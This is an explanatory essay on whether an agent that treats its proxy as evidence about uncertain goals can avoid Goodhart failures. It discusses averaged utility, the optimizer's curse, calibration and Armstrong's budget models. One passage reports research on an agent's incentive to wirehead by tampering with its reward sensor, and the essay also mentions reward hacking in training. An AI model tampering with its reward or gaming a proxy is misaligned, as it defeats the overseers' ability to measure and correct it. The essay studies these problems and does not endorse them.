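# Whether a Bayesian agent uncertain about its proxy can avoid Goodhart failures

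## The proposal to give an agent a probability distribution over goals

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives the example of a university department that wants successful research but cannot easily measure it, so it tries to maximise its number of publications. At first the research improves along with the count. But time is limited, and after a while the staff stop caring whether a paper is original or significant and send journals variations on the same one, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

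The publication count is a proxy, a function that an agent optimises in place of what people value. The agent may be a committee, a person or a machine. The true utility is the function that ranks outcomes by what people value. Whether such a function exists is debatable, but most of the arguments below assume that one does. A Goodhart failure is a loss of true utility that results from optimising a proxy. Developers of AI systems are in much the same position as the department. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they cannot train directly on what they want, so they train on a proxy reward built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks.

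David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: picking the highest proxy score also picks out the cases where the proxy errs upwards.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leads to unusual states, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
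- Adversarial: another agent, with different aims, exploits the proxy or corrupts it.

One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal and have it treat the publication count as evidence about that goal rather than as the goal itself. Daniel Dewey put forward a version of this in 2011. According to the wiki article *Value learning*, Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability, given its interaction with the world so far.

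To build such an agent, designers have to supply a set of value hypotheses, each a candidate for the true utility. They also supply a prior, which is the agent's probability for each hypothesis before any evidence, and an observation model, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update on evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. These new probabilities are the value posterior. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the action's value under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability in the value posterior.

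### The averaged utility

Call the hypotheses U₁ to Uₙ and their current probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The expected value of an action a is then

p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a).

This sum gives one number for each action, so it is itself a utility function, referred to here as the averaged utility. If an agent is unsure of its goal, maximises expected value and can learn nothing more before it acts, it will choose exactly as if it were certain that the averaged utility was its only goal. Most of the dispute over the proposal depends on this equivalence.

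The result also holds for long sequences of actions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir studied a machine that watches an expert and treats the expert's actions as evidence about the expert's rewards. They proved that the best policy under uncertain rewards is the best policy for the mean reward. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, with weights that depend only on how often, and how soon, the policy visits that state. Averaging this sum over the possible rewards gives the same weighted sum of the mean rewards, so only the mean reward matters. This was convenient for Ramachandran and Amir because it replaced a difficult minimisation with an ordinary planning problem.

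Suppose an AI assistant plans the department's year and considers two hypotheses. Under U₁, the department values the number of results it publishes, and under U₂, it values their depth.

| Action | U₁ | U₂ | Average at 50:50 | Average at 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many short papers | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| One long project | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Some of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When U₁ and U₂ are equally probable, the assistant hedges by doing some of each. Once U₁ is more than 60% probable, it produces only short papers, which do nothing for U₂. Its choice is indistinguishable from that of an assistant whose designers had written in the values 7, 3 and 6 directly.

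The results in the table depend on an unstated assumption that both utility functions use the same units. Neth notes that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as fixed only up to a change of zero point and scale. Multiplying the U₂ column by ten doesn't change how U₂ ranks the three actions, but at 70:30 the long project now has the highest average, with 30 against 7 for short papers. So an agent that averages over hypotheses needs a common scale for their utilities as well as probabilities, and it can't get that scale from the ranking of outcomes under each hypothesis.

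Uncertainty may also make no difference to what the agent does. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, the proposal's most persistent defender, writes the true utility as the proxy plus an error. If the agent thinks every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average, and the agent simply maximises the proxy. Armstrong suggests giving the agent more information about the errors. People who worry about a nail factory that maximises "straight pieces of metal" believe that pushing this proxy to the limit would leave them worse off, in true nails, than some default policy would. If the agent shares that belief, the errors no longer cancel, and it stops simply maximising the proxy. Armstrong grants that this belief is not enough to lead the agent to a good goal, but it does change the agent's behaviour, which uncertainty alone did not.

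### What the prospect of learning changes

The identity holds only if the agent can learn nothing more before it acts. When it can still learn, the uncertain agent behaves differently from one with fixed values.

In the 70:30 case, the assistant would choose short papers and expect 7. If it can first ask the head of department, who knows the answer, it can then choose an action worth 10 whatever the answer is. Its expected value rises from 7 to 10, and the difference of 3 is the value of information, the most it would give up to ask. An assistant with the fixed values 7, 3 and 6 would give up nothing to ask, because no answer about the department's values would change what it maximises.

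Imperfect advice can still be useful. Suppose the assistant can ask a colleague who gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. If the colleague says "number", the probability of U₁ rises from 0.70 to about 0.90. If the colleague says "depth", it falls to about 0.37, and the long project (worth 6.3) narrowly beats doing some of each. Averaged over both answers, the assistant expects 8, which is 1 more than it would expect without the advice. Advice from a colleague who is right only 60% of the time has no value because it cannot change the choice. Short papers remain the best option after either answer, although after "depth" they beat doing some of each by only 6.1 to 6.

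I. J. Good showed in 1967 that evidence cannot lower expected utility if gathering it does not itself reduce utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a counterpart for agents who are unsure of their own values, proving that under quite general conditions, pausing to refine those values before acting has strictly positive expected utility. Good's theorem has exceptions, such as strategic settings where other agents respond to what the agent knows. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and traces the problem to the presuppositions of the proof.

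When the agent can learn, the averaged utility applies to whole histories instead of single actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines the value of a complete history as the average of its values under each reward function, weighted by the agent's probabilities at the end of that history. In the example, "ask the colleague, hear 'depth', start the long project" gets 6.3. But the weights depend on what the agent observes, which it can partly control, so it may gain by steering its evidence towards goals that are easy to satisfy. The paper shows that under some learning processes an agent can even do worse, with certainty, by every reward function it considers.

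*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent uncertain about its goal can still have an incentive to wirehead, that is, to tamper with its own reward sensor to get a high reading. Everitt and Hutter's agent uses reward readings only as evidence about the true utility. After a reading of r in some state, the only remaining hypotheses are those under which that state is worth r, so the agent values the state at r. Its expected value for every action therefore equals that of an agent that simply wants reward, and it has the same incentive to tamper. This happens because the observation model treats a reading from a doctored sensor as if it were accurate. Everitt and Hutter fix the problem by forbidding any action after which the agent would predict readings that do not match its own prior over utilities. For the remaining actions, the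 agent's objective reduces to the averaged utility under the prior, which removes the incentive to tamper. An agent that treats its proxy as evidence therefore also needs a sound model of how that evidence is produced.

### Best by the agent's beliefs, and good in fact

Suppose the department actually cares about depth. The assistant with the 70:30 distribution, having nobody to ask, chooses short papers, expects a utility of 7 and gets 0. It has made no error in reasoning. Its choice was best by its own beliefs, but this is true by definition, because "best" here means having the highest expected value under those beliefs. Whether the choice is good by the true utility depends on facts about the world, so further premises are needed to answer that.

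In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, asks what those premises might be. One could be that the true utility is drawn from the agent's distribution and that the agent is right about what counts as evidence. If seven departments in ten care about number, an assistant that serves many of them and cannot ask will average 7, and no other rule will do better. This premise would rule out every kind of Goodhart failure, because the model already covers extreme cases and adversaries. Another premise could be that the distribution captures exactly what the designers believe, which would at least make the agent's choice the best one according to their beliefs. Demski finds both premises unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution it can explicitly use, and a prior that someone has actually programmed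 can at best be good enough.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, reached a similar view in its *AISC team report* (2023). An agent with ideal beliefs about how the proxy relates to the true utility does as well as its information allows by maximising expected value. A real agent can only estimate those beliefs, so the objective it maximises is an estimate of the right one, and therefore another proxy. The team hoped this new proxy would be closer to its target than the original was. It doubted that adding beliefs about how good the agent's beliefs are would help further, since those would be estimates too.

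Defenders often assume something weaker, called realizability, which means that the agent gives the true hypothesis a positive probability. This matters because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the department cares most about teaching, the assistant will never learn this by asking, because it considers only number and depth. Demski notes that without realizability an agent's beliefs may never settle and can keep oscillating as evidence accumulates. But realizability guarantees little about any single choice, since depth ended up with nothing even though the assistant gave it a 30% probability.

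Armstrong replied that the proposal does need realizability and offered a way to secure it. If the designers define the correct utility as whatever a certain procedure constructs from the evidence and some stated normative assumptions, then a large enough set of utilities is guaranteed to contain it. This answers the formal worry, but it makes the proposal depend heavily on the normative assumptions, because any error in them becomes part of the definition of "correct".

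Bayesian rationality also does not pick out a good prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a standing dispute over which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias. The core rules alone do not determine whether someone who has seen a hundred black ravens should expect the next to be black. Errors in the prior, the set of hypotheses or the observation model all count as misspecification, and learning within the model may not correct them. Neth concludes that a perfectly coherent AI system could still kill everyone.

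### Defenders and doubters

Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) that ordinary expected-utility maximisation works well if the agent accounts for all the uncertainty and all the knowledge that people have about their values. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong still defends averaging against more cautious rules, but concedes that Goodhart problems will always remain where the agent is missing a key variable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also wants machines to be uncertain about human preferences, mainly because such a machine has a reason to let people correct it. Demski, the most detailed critic, earlier wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of failure, but now doubts the proposal because a mixture of somewhat wrong goals is itself a somewhat wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point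 in *Goodhart's Curse*, arguing that even if an agent's estimate of human values is locally unbiased, optimising it selects for the places where it is too high.

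## Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

The Bayesian remedy provably works against regressional Goodhart failures, which come from selecting for upward errors, as long as the agent's model is right. In the simplest example, an agent must choose one of several options and has a noisy estimate of the value of each. The estimates are unbiased, so the errors for any given option average zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if the agent takes the option with the highest estimate and expects about that much value from it, it will on average get less than it expects.

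Suppose that three options all have a true value of zero, and that the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With 30 options the gap is about 2, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, because more options mean more chances of a very large error. The gap is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put it at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, where the agent finds the best option 73% of the time. (Their original figure was only 0.22, because of an error in a simulation.)

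*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best, and write μ for true values and v for estimates. Then vₖ is at least vₘ, because the agent chose k, and μₖ is at most μₘ, because m is best. It follows that

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₘ − vₘ.

The right-hand side averages to zero because the estimate of m is unbiased. So the average surprise on the left cannot be positive, and it is negative whenever the agent has some chance of choosing the wrong option.

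The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes the forecast over-optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision a bad one.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's correction is to treat each estimate as evidence about a true value. The agent starts with a prior over true values and an observation model for the errors, works out the posterior mean of each option, and picks the highest. If the prior is normal with variance τ² and the error is normal with variance s², the posterior mean is

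prior mean + b × (estimate − prior mean), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The factor b lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate moves towards the prior mean, and moves further when the noise is larger. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose the university department has to choose one of 100 proposed projects, and a referee has scored each one. The true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the referee's errors are normal with variance 1, so the scores have variance 2. The highest of the 100 scores averages about 3.55. Here b is one half, so the Bayesian agent's posterior mean for the top project averages about 1.77, which is also the average of the project's true value. An agent that took the score at face value would on average expect twice the value it gets.

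Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean does not bring back the optimizer's curse, although one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since the correction only produces a new set of estimates to choose from. A posterior mean is right on average across all the projects that could have received a given score, whereas a raw score is right on average across repeated scorings of the same project. The agent chooses on the basis of the scores, so once the scores are fixed, the choice is fixed too, and choosing adds no bias to the posterior means. This holds for any number of options and any shape of distribution. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing by posterior means also gives at least as much true value on average as choosing by raw estimates.

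The correction can be large in practice. *SAGE* (2026) applies it to a system that tests changes to a language model's prompts and keeps the ones that seem to help. Chaining the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%. But the measurements had an average standard error of 3.05%, while the real effects had a standard deviation of only about 1.88%. This makes b about 0.28, so the correction reduces a typical change's measured advantage over the average change to just over a quarter of its size.

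### Errors that spoil the forecast, and errors that spoil the choice

All of this assumes that the agent has the right prior. Suppose the department's agent wrongly takes the variance of true values to be 4. Its b is then 0.8, so it expects 2.84 from the top project but still receives 1.77. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that agents usually err in this direction, because ignorance tends to make a prior too wide, and a very wide prior hardly shrinks the estimates. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used to select a winner and to evaluate it.

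The wrong variance doesn't change which project the agent picks. Every score shrinks by the same fraction, so the ranking is the same as it would be with the right prior or with no correction. The choice would go wrong only if the agent also had an option whose score did not shrink. For example, if the department could repeat an old project that it knows to be worth 2.5, the agent would usually reject it for a new one worth less than 2 on average.

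Unequal noise changes the choice more directly. Suppose one project has a score of 3 from a careful referee, with error variance 1, and another has a score of 4 from a careless referee, with error variance 9. The first project has b = 1/2 and a posterior mean of 1.5, while the second has b = 1/10 and a posterior mean of 0.4. An agent that assumes both referees have error variance 1 computes posterior means of 1.5 and 2, so it picks the second project and loses 1.1 on average. The loss remains with many options. If careful referees score 50 of the 100 projects and careless referees score the rest, the correct agent picks a project worth about 1.6 on average. The agent that ignores the difference between referees nearly always picks a carelessly scored project, and its picks are worth about 0.7 on average.

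An agent can base its prior partly on the estimates themselves. Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with the number of coins plus some random noise. One box has a label of 50 and almost no noise. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels run from 36 to 60 because the noise is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. These labels vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary, which suggests that the boxes hardly differ. An agent that estimated its prior from the labels would lower its estimate for the box marked 60 to about 49 and choose the box marked 50. Smith and Winkler recommend a hierarchical prior of this sort, which draws the estimates partly towards their own average.

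### When a higher score is worse news

So far, a higher score from an equally careful referee has always raised a project's expected value. This depends on the shape of the noise. A Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve but has far heavier tails, so very large errors are fairly common. The table gives a project's posterior mean when true values are normal with variance 1, first for normal noise with variance 1 and then for standard Cauchy noise.

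| Score | Posterior mean, normal noise | Posterior mean, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With Cauchy noise, the expected true value is highest at a score of about 2.5. A true value near 10 is almost impossible under the prior, but an error near 10 is not, so a score of 10 is almost certainly due to error and is weak evidence about the project. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a general result of this kind in 1973. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) summarises it: an outlying observation with heavy-tailed noise automatically loses its influence on the posterior. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the posterior for an outlying observation is instead centred between the prior mean and the observation, at a value that is improbable given either one.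 In the table this value is 5, five standard deviations from each.

An agent that wrongly assumes normal noise will therefore choose the scores it should discount. Given 100 projects with Cauchy noise, it picks the one with the highest score. It expects a value over 20 more than half the time, but receives about 0.06 on average. An agent with the correct model looks for a score near 2.5 and receives nearly 0.75 on average.

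The same thing can happen if the noise is normal but the agent doesn't know how noisy each estimate is. The *AISC team report* considers a case where every action's proxy score has a normal error whose standard deviation is itself random. An extreme score is then evidence that the score is unreliable, so the expected true value rises with the score at first, then falls back towards the prior mean.

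Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied an agent that simply demands a higher and higher proxy score. They proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back, in the limit, to that of an option picked at random. If the errors have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and true values have no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. They also examined reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an output. One such model's scores for 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, but they warn that future reward models may differ and that the errors are probably not independent of the true values.

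If the errors are not independent of the true values, light-tailed errors no longer guarantee much. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same work, describes a case where the error is normally distributed for options of ordinary value and zero for exceptional ones. Nearly every very high score then belongs to an ordinary option with a large error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the goal can never be negative and maximising the proxy drives the goal's expected value to zero, which is worse than picking an option at random. In all these cases an agent with the right joint distribution of values and errors would still avoid the failure, but it has to know much more than the average size of the errors.

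Extreme scores can also be genuine. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) addresses the mistake of shrinking them too much. A normal prior shrinks the estimate for a truly exceptional case by an amount that grows without bound as the score becomes more extreme. With a Cauchy prior and normal noise, the agent instead increasingly ignores the prior and trusts the measurement. So when a score is far from what the agent expected, its estimate depends mostly on whether it gave the prior or the noise the heavier tail, and it may have very little data about either tail.

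### Demski's objection and calibrated learning

Abram Demski once defined a regressional failure as a predictable disappointment. A Bayesian agent never predicts its own disappointment, because if it did, it would already have lowered its estimate. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski objects that the disappointment is then unpredictable only relative to the agent's prior, and someone else with access to the agent's records might predict it easily. The agent that takes the prior variance to be 4 expects 2.84 and gets 1.77, and if it treats that variance as certain, it will make the same mistake over the next thousand rounds.

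If the agent had been unsure about the variance and given some probability to values near 1, it would have learned the right value from a thousand results. This assumes realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. When none is, more data might not remove the bias.

Demski therefore asks for calibration, which here means that nobody can systematically improve the agent's estimates by moving them up or down according to their size. For yes-or-no events, this means that events the forecaster gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can achieve this in the long run, as Ji and Gu (2026) recount in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*. Their result needs no prior and no true hypothesis, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Calibrated Regression Against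 An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) extends it to numerical outcomes within a known range. Such a learner would notice that it gets results of 1.77 when it forecasts 2.84, and would lower those forecasts.

Learning can be calibrated without being Bayesian. Demski's example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that has good calibration properties but no satisfying Bayesian account. Armstrong claims that accounting for all our uncertainty removes the Goodhart problem. Demski is willing to accept this only for regressional failures, and only if the accounting includes something like calibration.

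Calibration alone does not produce good choices. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) points out that perfectly calibrated forecasts can be highly inaccurate. In the example of the 100 projects with careful and careless referees, an agent that does not know which referee is which could learn from experience what projects with each score are worth on average. It would then expect about 0.7 from its choice and get about 0.7, while an agent that knew which referee was which would get 1.6.

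To become calibrated, a learner also has to see the results of its choices. The forecasters in these theorems see the true outcome after every round. An agent that only ever sees a proxy can become calibrated about the proxy, but this does not make it calibrated about the true utility.

Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee doesn't cover extreme values that the agent has seldom met. Deshpande and colleagues guarantee calibration only for forecasts that the agent makes infinitely often. Ji and Gu use a measure of error that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, and prove that the total error over T forecasts must be on the order of the square root of T in the worst case. For a million forecasts, that is on the order of a thousand. The average error is then tiny, but a few hundred forecasts in an unusual range could all be badly wrong without pushing the total above that level.

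Hard optimisation takes the agent into such a range. Suppose one score in 100,000 is a typing error, which could be any number between −100 and 100 regardless of the project. An agent that has chosen from 100 projects a hundred times has seen 10,000 scores, and there is a 90% chance none was a typing error. Its forecasts have been accurate. If it now chooses from a million projects, about ten scores will be typing errors, and the highest score is almost certain to be one of them. A Bayesian agent whose observation model allowed for typing errors would ignore a score of 50 the first time it saw one, whereas a calibrated learner would first have to choose such projects and see how they turned out.

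## Spending a budget on a thousand things people might value

An agent can measure everything accurately and still cause a Goodhart failure if its proxy covers only part of what people value. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong uses a small model to argue that an expected-value maximiser can avoid this if it knows that people value other things too. The model has 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. For the university department, the five might include publications and grant income, and the thousand might include the originality of the research and staff morale.

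The agent has a budget of 1,000, and the level of each variable is the square root of what the agent spends on it, so quadrupling the spending doubles the level. If the agent's goal is the mean of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, which raises each one to about 14.1 and leaves all the other variables at zero.

### Spreading the budget

Suppose the designers define the goal as the mean of all 105 variables that matter. The agent can't calculate this mean, but it can calculate its expected value. A variable that matters with probability p and receives spending x contributes p√x to the expected total, and one more unit of spending adds about p/(2√x). At the best allocation this gain is the same for every variable, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving money between variables. So the level √x is proportional to p, and spending is proportional to p².

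Since p is 1 for a known variable and 1/10 for an uncertain one, a known variable gets 100 times as much money. Each known variable gets 66.7 and reaches a level of about 8.2, while each uncertain one gets 0.67 and reaches about 0.82. The uncertain variables together get two thirds of the budget.

The true value, which is the mean of the 105 variables that matter, is then 1.17, against 0.67 for the plan that funds only the five. Luck plays no part in this, because all the uncertain variables are at the same level and the result is the same whichever 100 matter. (These figures follow from the square-root rule. Armstrong's graph puts the expected value at about 0.13, apparently on a different scale.)

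The result also holds when the agent is fairly wrong about the number of hidden variables. An agent that believed 50 of the thousand mattered would still achieve 1.10, and one that believed 200 mattered would achieve 1.12. Not knowing which variables matter makes a much bigger difference. An agent that knew would spend about 9.5 on each of the 105 and achieve 3.09.

### When losing one thing spoils the rest

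Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much spending to reach the same level. An agent that maximises the expected mean nearly abandons these, because its money does more good elsewhere. With 40 stiff variables, it leaves each at about 0.02.

Armstrong finds this unsatisfactory because some of the stiff variables probably matter, and people believe that human value is fragile. That phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, which argues that losing a single dimension of value can make the whole future worthless. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

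To give the agent this belief, Armstrong replaces the mean with the minimum, so an outcome is only as good as the lowest of the 105 variables that matter. The table compares the three goals with 40 stiff variables. The last two columns show how well each plan does on average if the true utility is the mean or the minimum.

| Agent's goal | Known level | Other ordinary level | Stiff level | True utility, if the mean | True utility, if the minimum |
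|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The agent with the third goal protects all the variables equally. The chance that at least one of the 40 stiff variables matters is nearly 99%, and if one does, raising the other variables above its level achieves nothing. So the agent spends 62% of its budget on the stiff variables, although only about four of them matter.

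Under these rules the agent would protect even a single stiff variable, because raising it to the level of the rest lowers everything by about 2%, while leaving it at zero means a 10% chance of losing everything. In Armstrong's graph the change is more gradual. The agent mostly neglects stiff variables when there are few of them, accepting the risk that they matter, and protects them all by the time there are 40. This pattern fits a harsher rule, under which the same money raises a stiff variable only a fortieth as far, so equal levels cost 1,600 times as much. Under that rule, the agent starts protecting all the stiff variables fully when there are 39.

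### Where the caution comes from

In the version with the mean, the agent spreads its budget because of diminishing returns. If levels were proportional to spending, a unit of money would always add ten times as much expected value when spent on a known variable as on an uncertain one. The agent would then put its whole budget into the five known variables, as it would if it were unaware of the other hundred. Slightly diminishing returns would hardly change this. If levels rose with the 0.9 power of spending, each uncertain variable would get one ten-billionth as much as each known one.

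In the version with the minimum, the belief in fragility is enough, because money spent raising any variable above the lowest important one is wasted however returns behave. In a reply under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong describes the general assumption as a smooth minimum, a function that depends mostly on the lowest variables but still allows some trade-offs. Neth makes a related but weaker assumption, that the best attainable outcomes never reduce everything the proxy omits to its lowest level.

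The designers supply both ingredients, and the agent does not learn them from evidence. The results in the table depend heavily on getting them right. If the true utility is the minimum, an agent that maximises the expected mean gets almost nothing. An agent that maximises the expected minimum gets 0.62 when the true utility is the mean, slightly less than the plan that ignored the thousand uncertain variables. Using a strict minimum also assumes more than Yudkowsky claims, since he grants in the essay that some losses would not destroy all value.

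### A robot that is right to go to an extreme

In 2019 Armstrong described a case without either ingredient. A robot stands in a row of three squares. Under one value hypothesis it earns 1 point for each turn on the left square, and under the other it earns 1 point for each turn on the right. The robot gives the left hypothesis a probability of 50.1% and can learn nothing more, so it goes left and stays there forever.

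Armstrong argues that the robot is correct, although its behavior looks like a Goodhart failure because a hypothesis with a probability of 49.9% has no influence at all. Suppose someone wants the robot on the right but doesn't yet know which hypothesis will turn out more probable. If each has an equal chance of doing so, a robot that follows the more probable one offers an even chance of a reward on every turn, while a robot that walks back and forth is on the right only one turn in four. This person would therefore choose the first robot in advance, and would regret it only after learning that the left hypothesis was more probable.

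People still find the robot's behaviour alarming as a model of AI, and Armstrong's explanation is that the example leaves out things they know about their values. For instance, they think a world with both friendship and fun is better than one with twice as much friendship and no fun. The fear of Goodhart failures is therefore information about human values, and designers should give it to the agent. Armstrong's conditions are that the correct hypothesis is on the agent's list, its probability is not unfairly low, and all the hypotheses use comparable scales.

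When Armstrong adds diminishing returns, so that a turn on a square earns 1/(log n + 1) after n earlier turns there, the robot keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever positive probabilities it starts with. But its first switch may take a very long time. If the left hypothesis has a probability of 90%, the robot spends about 3,000 turns on the left before it first goes right, even ignoring the time the walk takes. At 99%, it spends about 10⁴² turns.

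A good compromise can have the same effect even without diminishing returns, as "some of each" did for the department's assistant at 50:50. Other options make matters worse. For example, the robot would prefer a square worth 1.5 under the left hypothesis and −0.1 under the right one, so it would do harm if the right hypothesis were true.

### Telling the agent what people fear

Even a vague fear that maximising the proxy will leave people worse off gives the agent information. In the nail factory example from *All I know is Goodhart*, the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose the default policy makes 100 and the policy that maximises the proxy makes a million. The proxy is then 999,900 higher, so if people are right that they would be worse off, the error (the true utility minus the proxy) must fall by more than 999,900. A more powerful agent would raise the proxy further,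 so the same belief would rule out more possible errors.

One reader objected that this rules out only one policy, and that the agent could find a very different one that scores almost as high on the proxy and is just as harmful. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't help much. Another reader gave an example in which the true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y cannot exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 increases the true utility from 22 to 30. Raising x to 20 forces y to zero and reduces the true utility to 20, which is lower than at the start. To know when to stop, an agent would need to know how much y matters and when the shared resource runs out, and a general warning about Goodhart's law doesn't include that information.

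Designers can also pass on their knowledge through examples. A robot told to avoid one harm tends to find the nearest plan that the instruction doesn't forbid. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that loses 1 point for every turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. It goes around the baby and crushes vases instead. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. From other labelled examples, it infers that people value about one type of object in six, each worth a tenth as much as a baby. Its best route takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

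The designers' estimate of one in six may be too low. In Armstrong's story, people first say they value one object in twelve. After the robot has crushed too many, they raise this to one in nine and then one in six, although with hindsight they value one in three. The robot notices that they keep underestimating and moves to one in three by itself. Crushing an unknown object now has an expected loss of 3.3 instead of 1.7, so a two-turn detour to spare one becomes worthwhile. Demski noted that this resembles calibration, and like calibration, it requires the robot to see what people think after the damage.

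Wei Dai asked how the robot could discover an error to which its designers had given zero probability. For example, they might have made it certain that some harmful kind of computation has a value of zero. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped. Dai also objected that an agent which never resolves its uncertainty would waste vast resources on things people turn out not to value. In the budget model, this waste is the difference between 1.17 and 3.09. Armstrong considers such a loss acceptable when the alternative is probably a Goodhart failure, particularly if human values have diminishing returns to resources.

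### Objections to the budget model

A reader of the 2018 post asked about people who notice where the agent's money is going and divert it to their own ends. Armstrong answered that the model doesn't really deal with them. An opponent who could influence which variables matter could also hurt the agent that maximises the expected mean. With 99 stiff variables, this agent expects 1.13, but it would get 0.43 if the 100 hidden variables were the 99 stiff ones and one other. A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes a similar point about landmines. A driver who cannot predict where an opponent has laid them has to plan for the most damaging choice. An agent that keeps every variable at the same level is safe from an opponent who influences which variables matter, but not from theft.

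The same reader asked what happens if people's values change, and Armstrong again conceded that the model leaves this out. If people stopped caring about one of the hidden hundred and started caring about another ordinary variable from the thousand, the agent's plan would be just as good as before. But if they stopped caring about one of the five known variables, the agent would waste a fifteenth of the budget until somebody told it about the change.

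Another objection was that optimisation might break the relationship between the variables and what people care about. Armstrong replied that an agent which expects this, and includes it in its utility function, will act more conservatively. This is true, but the designers again have to foresee the problem.

One commenter thought the approach would fail computationally because an agent could not take so many variables into account. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 variables from 1,000. To calculate the mean, the agent needs only the probability that each variable matters. The minimum depends on which variables matter together, and it is easy to calculate here only because Armstrong treats all the ordinary variables alike and all the stiff ones alike. Real values would rarely be so uniform, so the objection is strongest against the more cautious agent, which uses the minimum.

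Armstrong raised two further problems in the post. Someone has to list the thousand variables, and some of them might be things people want less of. Suppose the agent thinks more competition among the department's staff is equally likely to be good or bad. If the benefit or harm is proportional to the change, the two possibilities cancel. The agent then spends nothing on competition, but it also has no reason to limit how much its other plans raise or lower it.

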